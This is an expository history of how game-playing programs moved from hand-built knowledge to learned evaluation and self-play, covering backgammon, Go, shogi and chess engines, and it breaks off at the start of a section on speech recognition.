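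Deep Blue used its computing power during the game, to search. TD-Gammon used most of its power beforehand, to train an evaluation function.

### Why self-play worked in this game

Self-play had a poor reputation before TD-Gammon, because a program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow style that fails against other opponents. Tesauro thought backgammon avoided this largely because the dice lead to a wide variety of positions however the network plays. The dice also make it easier to learn to estimate the chance of winning, because a small change in a backgammon position usually changes that chance only slightly, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

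Backgammon checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random play eventually produces a winner, which gives the program a result to learn from. In a game without dice, two networks with random weights might repeat the same moves forever.

The order in which the network learned helped too. In the first few thousand games, it picked up simple rules such as "blots are bad" and "points are good", which a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express. With those rules alone, it played better than a typical human beginner, and they gave it a sound base for learning ideas that depend on context. For example, a player's 7 point is valuable early in the game but a liability once the other checkers are home. Tesauro expected such sums to be much less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it. Researchers still tried the approach in those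 games, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces AlphaGo's self-play back to TD-Gammon.

### Pollack and Blair's objection

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested whether backgammon is so well suited to self-play that the learning method hardly mattered. They deliberately chose a crude method that used no gradients or temporal differences. They started with a champion network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero, and made a challenger by adding random noise to the weights. The two networks played a few games in pairs, with the same dice rolls for both games in a pair. If the challenger won clearly (at first, three games out of four), the champion's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's.

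After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had released, and Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45 per cent. They believed this was close to the level of Tesauro's 1992 raw-board networks. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to self-play and to the nature of backgammon. In their network's games, each side usually kept a 15 to 85 per cent chance of winning as long as the two sides could still hit each other's pieces. An early mistake therefore rarely decided the game, and the network could still learn from later moves.

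Pollack and Blair had not been able to test Tesauro's networks against Pubeval. Tesauro did so in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) and reported win rates of 50.7 per cent with 10 hidden units, 55.7 with 20 and 60.2 with 40. Pollack and Blair's network had 20 hidden units and won 40 to 45 per cent, so it is best compared with the Tesauro network that won about 56 per cent. Tesauro equated that gap with 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his network won 41 per cent and its weights stayed very small. Such a network behaves like a simple weighted sum, so their crude method had probably learned only the "blots are bad" part of the game.

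Tesauro's figures show that TD learning did matter. Pollack and Blair still had a point that backgammon suits learning by self-play, because randomly changing thousands of weights would probably achieve very little in most games. Tesauro himself called it surprising that their method worked at all.

### Top-level play without hand-made features

For decades after TD-Gammon, strong programs still relied on some human help. GNU Backgammon, the standard open-source program, combines hand-made features with three small networks. Its developers first trained the networks through self-play, then refined them on selected positions using rollout results.

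In *PureTD*, Strehl (2026) returned to Tesauro's raw-board input and trained a network only by self-play. The network has 563,000 weights, about 70 times as many as Tesauro's 40-unit network, and it trained on about 250 million games instead of 200,000. Training took about 70 hours on one workstation. For much of the training, Strehl made the learning targets less noisy by averaging over all 21 distinct dice rolls.

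PureTD's error rate without look-ahead is 0.80, measured with the leading commercial program, eXtreme Gammon. Players generally regard an error rate below about 2 as superhuman. PureTD beat GNU Backgammon by 0.027 points per game over 10 million games, although GNU Backgammon was looking one turn ahead. With two turns of look-ahead, GNU Backgammon won by 0.021 points per game, but it needed roughly 70 to 100 times as much computing time per decision.

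Hand-made features are therefore unnecessary for superhuman backgammon, though Strehl describes PureTD's strength only as near the state of the art. The features helped in 1991, when networks were small and training was slow, and more than 30 years passed before anyone published a complete method for doing without them. Even in 2026, the developers of three other strong programs reported that self-play alone had stalled, and they trained their networks on GNU Backgammon's evaluations instead. Some of them may have stopped too early, since PureTD improved again after long periods with no visible progress.

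Strehl also replaced the doubling formula. PureTD learned when to double the same way it learned to move its checkers. It won by an average of about 0.015 points per game against a network of the same size that used a standard formula.

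## Playouts, tree search and neural networks in Go

Until 2006, Go programs could rely on neither search, as chess programs could, nor evaluation, as backgammon programs could. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent removes a group from the board by filling its last *liberty*, or empty neighboring point. The player who controls more territory wins. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Judging a position therefore depends largely on working out which groups will survive ("life and death").

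Amateur Go players start at a high kyu number and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then up from 1 dan. A difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Professionals have their own dan scale.

### Programs built from Go knowledge

*Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) describes how the engineered programs developed. The earliest programs treated each stone as a source of influence that fades with distance. One of them beat an absolute beginner in the late 1960s. In the 1970s, Bruce Wilcox's program began to reason about groups and zones. Goliath, which won the Ing Cup for computers every year from 1989 to 1991, relied heavily on patterns to recognise typical situations and suggest moves.

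David Fotland wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest commercial programs, part-time over ten years. According to *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993), the program contained about 30,000 lines of code for playing the game, some 200 rules that suggested plausible moves, more than 36,000 moves from standard corner sequences (*joseki*), and several hundred patterns covering 8 × 8 sections of the board. The eye-analysis code took up 2,400 lines. To evaluate a position, the program worked out which stones were connected, how many eyes each group had or could make, how strong each group was, and finally how firmly each side controlled every point.

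The rules for plausible moves saved time, as in Mac Hack, but Fotland also wanted them to exclude bad moves that the evaluation function might score too highly.

Bouzy's program, Indigo, classified a group as dead only if it had too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to join, and no chance of winning a fight against an enemy neighbour. The program then counted the dead stones as the opponent's and merged them with the surrounding groups, so misjudging a single group could move a large area from one side's score to the other's.

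These programs could look competent. *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, a commentary on games between top programs, describes them as building territory, avoiding weak groups, playing a normal endgame and making few really big mistakes. Many Faces had an American rank of 13 kyu in 1993. The strongest programs of this type eventually reached 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server, although ranks from different systems are not strictly comparable. They did far worse against people who knew their weaknesses. The program Handtalk earned a 3 kyu diploma in Japan, yet Janice Kim beat it in 1998 after giving it more than 20 handicap stones. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, beat Many Faces after giving it 29 stones.

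### Why alpha-beta failed

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position, roughly seven times as many as in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning would have to score 31 million positions to search six half-moves ahead, against about 86,000 in chess. The Go program Many Faces examined fewer than 100 positions per move, too few to try every legal move once.

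The program was slow because its evaluation function was slow. A chess program can get a useful score by counting pieces, but counting territory works poorly in Go because a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to compensate. Counting the points each side holds is fast, but it gives the right answer only once every point is settled. Bouzy and Cazenave found that a program playing itself needed about 720 moves to settle every point on a full-size board, while people agree on the result and stop after about 250.

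The 9 × 9 board helps to separate the difficulty of search from the difficulty of evaluation. Bouzy and Cazenave cite estimates of about 10^40 possible positions for 9 × 9 Go and 10^50 for chess, so 9 × 9 Go should have been easier to search, but programs were still weak at it. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that evaluation was the main obstacle and that faster computers alone could not remove it.

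### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can evaluate a Go position by playing it out many times to the end of the game, where counting the score is easy, and averaging the results, as in a backgammon rollout. Go has no dice to vary the games, so both sides choose their moves more or less at random in each simulated game, or *playout*. Bernd Brügmann applied this idea to Go in 1993. In 2001, Bouzy and Cazenave reported that a very simple program of this kind beat much more complex ones on the 9 × 9 board.

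Plain averaging can overrate a move that few replies refute. If a move loses to only one of 20 replies, a random opponent misses that reply 95 per cent of the time, so the move looks excellent. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom (2006) addressed this by growing a search tree from the playouts, so that the simulated opponent chooses better replies as results accumulate. As the number of simulations rises, the estimated value of a position shifts gradually from the average result towards the minimax value.

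*Monte Carlo tree search* repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the stored tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Playout.** It plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Update.** It adds one visit, and the result, to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.
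4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position from the playout to the tree.

The score used in the descent has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its time on moves that have done well, but a good move may have had bad luck in its first few playouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), took their answer from the problem of a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), gives each move the score

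*W*/*n* + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *W* is the number of wins that followed, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *C* is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

Suppose *C* = 1 and a position has 100 visits split between two moves. The first move has 33 wins in 60 tries, so it scores 0.550 + 0.277 = 0.827. The second has 20 wins in 40 and scores 0.500 + 0.339 = 0.839. The program tries the second move next, although its win rate is lower. If that playout is a loss, the second move's score drops to 0.823 and the program returns to the first move. If it is a win, the score rises to 0.848 and the program tries the second move again.

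Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In tests on artificial game trees, UCT needed about as many simulations to find the right move as alpha-beta needed to examine final positions. However, the proof gives no useful limit on the time UCT needs in a real game of Go, and strong programs departed from the formula. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review by developers of the method, reports that the best value of *C* in the program MoGo was zero. MoGo had another source of information about neglected moves, because it also counted how often a move led to a win when it came later in a simulation.

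This search is selective, like that of the early chess programs that discarded moves by handwritten rules. But it uses simulation results to select which moves to explore, and it can still return to a move it has neglected.

Go programs still used hand-built knowledge, but they no longer needed a handwritten function to judge unfinished positions. In its playouts, MoGo chose randomly among moves that fit its developers' expert patterns. Other programs kept such patterns but learned their weights from human games. MoGo performed best when it combined statistics on expert games with handwritten knowledge to choose which moves to search first.

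### A fast rise and then a slower one

Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the 9 × 9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. MoGo entered its first tournaments on a 9 × 9 server that July with a rating of 1650, and by early August it was the top-ranked program there, at 1920 (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, 2006, *MoGo*). In 2009 the program Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a professional of the highest rank, in an even 9 × 9 game.

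Progress on the full board took longer. In 2008 MoGo beat a professional with the help of a nine-stone handicap, and in 2010 the program Zen won with six stones. By the time of the 2012 review, Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, which put it in the top 5 per cent of the server's ranked players. Reaching that level had taken about six years of work on the new method, while the best engineered programs had taken decades to reach 6 kyu, nine ranks lower.

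Progress then slowed. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013), Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud still judged programs to be far weaker than the best humans. In 2015 Zen and Crazy Stone were ranked 6 dan, only two ranks above Zen's earlier level, and rated about 1,000 Elo points below Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional. The programs still evaluated positions with quick playouts, which are often wrong, and guided their searches with policies that were simple weighted sums of features.

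### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two types of convolutional neural network. A *policy network* takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. A *value network* takes a position and predicts the winner.

Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network of 13 layers on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. They then trained a copy through self-play, making its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

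When the value network was trained on human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play itself and trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training set. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the strong policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

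As AlphaGo searched down the tree, it gave each move a bonus proportional to the policy network's probability for that move, divided by one plus the number of times the move had been visited. When the search reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's prediction with the result of one fast playout. The policy network trained on human games worked better in this search than the stronger copy trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

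They measured what each part contributed by removing it and playing a tournament at five seconds per move:

| Version of AlphaGo (one machine) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

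Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, was rated 1929 in the same tournament. Removing any part of AlphaGo lowered its rating, and removing the policy network lowered it the most, by 813 points. No part on its own came close to Crazy Stone's rating. The playouts-only version was weak partly because AlphaGo's playouts contained less handcrafted knowledge than those of its rivals. The losses from removing each part add up to far more than the gap between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, because each part helped correct the others' errors.

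AlphaGo still combined learning with hand-built knowledge. Its networks received the position as 48 layers of information. Most came straight from the rules, such as the number of liberties, but some showed whether a move would succeed in a *ladder*, a chase that can run across the whole board, and one marked moves that would fill the player's own eyes. When Silver and colleagues tested a version of AlphaGo whose policy network received little more than the colors of the stones, it won only 15 per cent of games against the standard version.

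### The matches of 2015 and 2016

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. For the match, AlphaGo ran on many machines with a total of 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), which made it about 250 Elo points stronger than it was on a single machine with 48 processors and eight GPUs. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its networks chose and judged them better.

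In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It had larger networks, and its value network had learned from games the whole program played against itself, rather than games played by the policy network alone.

Sutton's essay attributes the success in Go to search and learning from self-play. Those were the main factors, but the essay omits that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee also depended on human games and hand-designed inputs.

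### AlphaGo Zero

The next version did without both. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used a single network that produced both the move probabilities *p* and the predicted result *v*. It began with random weights and saw only the stones on the board and the recent history of moves. There were no playouts. Training was a loop:

1. The program plays itself. For each move it runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network, and the share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
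2. It stores every position with its π and, once the game is over, with the result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss).
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over the production of training games.

Step 3 minimises the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

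The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third penalises large weights θ. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but the search uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability up towards 0.5. The next round of search starts from this better estimate and can use its simulations to look for even better moves.

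AlphaGo Zero's training loop works because search chooses better moves than the network that guides it would choose alone. TD-Gammon had learned mostly from its own predictions without help from search, and earlier attempts at similar methods in Go had reached only a weak amateur level. Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger after training. Its final network had an Elo rating of 3055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead and 5185 with search.

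After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0, running on four of Google's neural-network chips while the older version used 48.

The newer program also had a better network, so that score doesn't measure only how much human knowledge had been holding the older one back, though it is often taken that way. In a separate test on identical training data, Silver and colleagues found that a more modern layer design added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

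In a fairer comparison, a network of the same design was trained to predict human moves. The human-trained player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training. This shows that imitation has a limit, as Tesauro's expert-trained backgammon networks had already suggested, but it doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start.

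Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing the effect of human knowledge. Master used the same design and training method as Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and the playouts. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger version of Zero, after 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11, so human knowledge was clearly unnecessary by then. It is harder to tell whether that knowledge did any harm, because the two programs differed in their starting weights, their inputs and their use of playouts.

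During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common joseki and later replaced some of them with variations previously unknown to professionals. It learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge still built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the 19 × 19 grid, and the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. They even dropped the ban on filling one's own eyes, a ban all earlier programs had used. The same approach, with fewer assumptions about symmetry, became AlphaZero.

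### KataGo and the price of doing without knowledge

Learning Go from scratch took a lot of computation. ELF OpenGo, a public replication of AlphaZero, used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which surpassed ELF's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimates that KataGo needed 50 times less computation.

Much of KataGo's gain in efficiency came from improvements that might work in any game, but some came from knowledge of Go. Its network received hand-engineered input features, and during training it also had to predict which player would end up owning each point on the board. A finished game has one winner but 361 points whose ownership can be checked, so these predictions give the network much more specific feedback. KataGo does not use them to choose its moves. Wu treats the gain from Go-specific techniques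 as a measure of how inefficient the purely general method still was.

Hand-built knowledge was therefore still useful to a developer with 30 GPUs, two years after AlphaGo Zero had shown that a Go program could do without it. But it did not replace computation for long. KataGo's first run took 513 GPU-days, and its later networks took more than 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

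### Blind spots and repairs

Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was poor at Go in general. Its main method, the *cyclic attack*, leads KataGo to form a large group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack still worked when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, so more search did not reliably prevent it. A human player learned the method and won with it unaided.

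Such a gap could last because KataGo had learned from games against itself, and an opponent that never builds towards this position cannot punish the mistake. Tesauro had thought that dice, which Go lacks, protected backgammon programs from this danger.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results:

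| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Wins for a newly trained cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after training on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The repairs made the attack harder. Attackers won less often than in the original attack, and the 2024 attacker needed a larger, oblong ring. But each repaired network had learned to handle particular rings without learning to judge rings in general. Two other defences, repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network, also failed against new cyclic attacks. The shapes inside the rings differed between attacks, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes all of them as easy for a human to play correctly.

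## Learned evaluation in chess and shogi

Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go before learned networks provided one. Chess programmers, by contrast, had written very good ones and kept refining them for two decades after Deep Blue, until programs on ordinary computers played far better than any human. Shogi programmers turned to learning much earlier than chess programmers did.

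### Bonanza

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has a 9 × 9 board, and players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible positions at 10^71, compared with 10^47 for chess. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist at Tohoku University, wrote Bonanza, a shogi program that learned its evaluation weights from about 60,000 expert games. He describes the method, which he called "optimal control of minimax search results", in *局面評価の学習を目指した探索結果の最適制御* (2006).

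The program takes a position from an expert game, searches a short way ahead after each legal move, and compares the scores. Suppose the expert's move scores +20, a second move +50 and a third −200. If the expert chose well, the second move's score is too high relative to the first, so the method adjusts the weights of the features that differ between the two lines of play. The third move needs almost no correction. Hoki combined the disagreements over all positions into one quantity and used its gradient to find better weights. He had to rule out the useless solution in which every weight is zero, and he added constraints against overfitting because he was fitting more than 10,000 weights to a limited number of games.

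Hoki believed Bonanza's learning method was the first automatic method to produce a practically useful evaluation function for chess or a related game. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2006 and again in 2013, by which time its developers were fitting more than 40 million weights.

Bonanza combined hand-designed parts with learned weights. It kept alpha-beta search, and Hoki chose the features that the weights would apply to. According to Chess Programming Wiki, the learned values were held in tables that scored pieces by their squares and the king's location.

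### Why chess programmers kept their own functions

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, describes the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's chess opponent. Stockfish 8 was a free program developed by volunteers, and it won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum, like Shannon's formula, with separate piece values for the middlegame and endgame, and terms for mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and much else. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning.

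Researchers had tried learned alternatives to handwritten evaluation functions. NeuroChess (1995) fed 175 handmade features into a neural network and won 13 per cent of its games against the program GNU Chess. Giraffe (2015) learned from self-play and reached the standard of an international master, and DeepChess (2016) learned from human games and played like a strong grandmaster. Both were far weaker than the best programs of the time. Neural networks took so long to evaluate each position that no alpha-beta program using one could compete with programs that used faster handwritten functions.

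### What AlphaZero received and what it learned

AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's training loop, with almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. For chess, its developers gave it:

- **The rules**, so that it could work out the result of each move and recognise the end of a game.
- **A convolutional network shaped to fit the board.** Its input was 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, which showed the pieces in the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights and similar facts. Its output included a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves.
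- **Monte Carlo tree search**, with 800 simulations per move during training.
- **Two facts about typical games**: the usual number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration, and a maximum length, after which the game counted as a draw.

Convolution suits chess less well than Go, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero also had to predict draws, and it could not use the board symmetries that had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much training data. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go while learning to predict the consequences of moves instead of using the rules to calculate them.

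AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training. Its self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs), so those four hours amounted to about 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The full chess run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games.

AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings without seeing a human game. It also sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) interprets these sacrifices as a sign that its evaluation depended more on context than rule-based evaluation functions did.

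### The two matches against Stockfish

The preprint reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the result was "not particularly meaningful", a comment Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Romstad objected to Stockfish's settings and to the fixed minute per move. Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it identify critical moments and spend extra time on them, and the fixed limit made that work useless.

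chess24 lists two more complaints, an unusual number of processor cores and too little hash memory, where a program stores the results of positions it has already searched. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish examined about four billion positions in a minute, far more than one gigabyte could record. AlphaZero's four TPUs were also hard to compare with ordinary hardware.

The 2018 paper reported a new match under conditions much closer to those of the TCEC. ChessBase gives the larger hash size.

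| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
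| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

The first score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points and the second to about 52. The critics may have been right that the original conditions exaggerated the gap, although longer games also tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero still won under the fairer conditions. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book, and it beat Stockfish even when AlphaZero had only a tenth of the thinking time.

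The objection that AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different hardware cannot be fully answered. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero was not designed for ordinary processors, so Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was built for. AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions per second, but each of its evaluations required a pass through a deep network, so the difference in search speed does not measure the difference in computation.

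In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against the 2017 computer champion, Elmo. Elmo's evaluation used tables of the type Bonanza had introduced, with learned values, so the match was mostly a contest between two kinds of learning. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) nevertheless group Elmo with Stockfish as a "hand-crafted" engine in their blog post *AlphaZero*.

### Stockfish's hand-written function after AlphaZero

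AlphaZero never entered public tournaments, but its methods were used by a program that did, Leela Chess Zero, which is open-source and trained by volunteers on their own computers. Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2019. Stockfish, using a hand-written evaluation function, won the title back that October and then beat Leela itself in the July 2020 final, with 23 wins, 61 draws and 16 losses.

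According to its release announcement, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Some of that gain surely came from better search, but there is no sign here of the levelling-off that Sutton describes. Stockfish was a champion program when its developers replaced its hand-written evaluation function.

### NNUE, step by step

The replacement came from shogi. Nasu (2018), in *高速に差分計算可能なニューラルネットワーク型将棋評価関数*, proposed a neural network that ran on an ordinary processor as fast as the weighted sums most strong shogi programs used. The name NNUE is "efficiently updatable neural network" with its initials reversed. The first chess version worked as follows:

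1. **Input.** The program has a yes-or-no entry for every combination of a king's square, another piece's type and color, and that piece's square. There are about 41,000 such entries for each king, and at most 30 of them are "yes" at any time.
2. **First layer.** Each entry has its own column of 256 weights. The program adds up the columns of all the "yes" entries, which gives 256 numbers for each king.
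3. **Update.** When a knight moves, one entry changes to "no" and another to "yes". The program subtracts the first column from the stored sum and adds the second. This takes 512 operations per king, compared with up to 7,680 to add everything up again. A capture removes one more column. Only a king move requires a fresh sum, and only for that king.
4. **Later layers.** A few small layers turn the two sets of numbers into a score. The program recalculates these layers every time, but they are cheap.

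The design exploits the fact that alpha-beta search evaluates millions of positions that differ by only a move or two. The first layer resembles Bonanza's tables. The later layers can evaluate pieces in combination, while a weighted sum would have to score them separately.

Stockfish adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a match of 60,000 fast games between a version with the network and one with the hand-written evaluation function. The network gained 93 Elo points on a single processor thread, and 89 in a match of 40,000 games on eight threads. These tests came close to changing only the evaluation, whereas the AlphaZero match had changed the evaluation, the search and the hardware all at once. The network won even though it slowed the program. Copeland (2020), in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new version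 at half the old one's speed.

Stockfish kept its hand-written function at first. A change recorded the same day in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* limited the network to positions where material was fairly balanced, because the old function was faster and good enough elsewhere. Stockfish also trained its network on search scores for millions of positions. Those searches at first relied on the hand-written function, so some of its knowledge probably passed into the network.

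Stockfish's developers deleted its handcrafted evaluation function in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) nonetheless describes Stockfish 17, a later release, as relying on handcrafted evaluation functions.

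### What people still build into the strongest program

Stockfish combined its network with its existing fast alpha-beta search, which included many hand-tuned rules for ordering moves and for extending or pruning lines. The AlphaZero preprint had given reason to expect this combination to work poorly, because neural networks make occasional large errors and minimax can carry the largest one to the top of the tree, while Monte Carlo tree search averages errors out. Stockfish's results suggest that this problem is manageable, and that a less accurate network can be worth using if it lets the program search far more positions.

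Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, now depends on learning in a second way, because it learns its evaluations from Leela, a program built on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, came with a training system that could use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, in September 2026, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions.

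Hand-chosen features have also returned. In version 18, Stockfish's developers added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, although the network could in principle compute this from the positions of the pieces. Version 19 dropped some of these inputs as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo points over the previous one, though other changes contributed. Like Hoki, the developers chose the features by hand and let training set the weights.

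On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions per second, at least twice as many as Deep Blue did with its special chips. Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC title in a row in the season that ended in April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It beat Reckless 59–41. Reckless also combines alpha-beta search with a small network. It first applied to enter in August 2024 and took the place in the final that Leela had usually held.

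### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed search from play. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in the positions, which produced about 15 billion scores. They then trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict these scores. To choose a move, the program uses the network to predict a score for each legal move, without examining the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the highest score.

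Against human players, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though ratings for fast online games are not comparable with tournament ratings. It also solved chess puzzles at a rating of up to 2867. The network played without search, but it learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about 24 years. The researchers ran that search once, in advance, and the network reused its results in every game, as the word "amortized" in the title suggests.

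In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) designed their networks to play well rather than to imitate a search program. One of the networks recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only move that drew. Fortresses are difficult for search because nothing changes however far ahead a program looks. Search still helps in tournaments, however, and every program that has played Stockfish in a TCEC final has used it.

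## From linguistic rules to hidden Markov models in speech recognition

Unlike a game program, which receives the exact position on the board, a speech recogniser has to work out words from a sound wave, and the same word sounds different in another voice, a noisier room or a different sentence. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a study group led by Allen Newell recommended in 1971 using many more kinds of knowledge, from speech sounds and pronunciation to grammar and meaning. Raj Reddy and James Baker, who both built systems in the period, co-wrote the review.

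The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) then funded five years of work on "speech understanding". It wanted a system by 1976 that accepted connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. The system was allowed to use an artificial grammar and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It had to misinterpret fewer than 10 per cent of sentences and execute no more than about 300 million instructions per second of speech.

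### Hearsay-II's shared workspace

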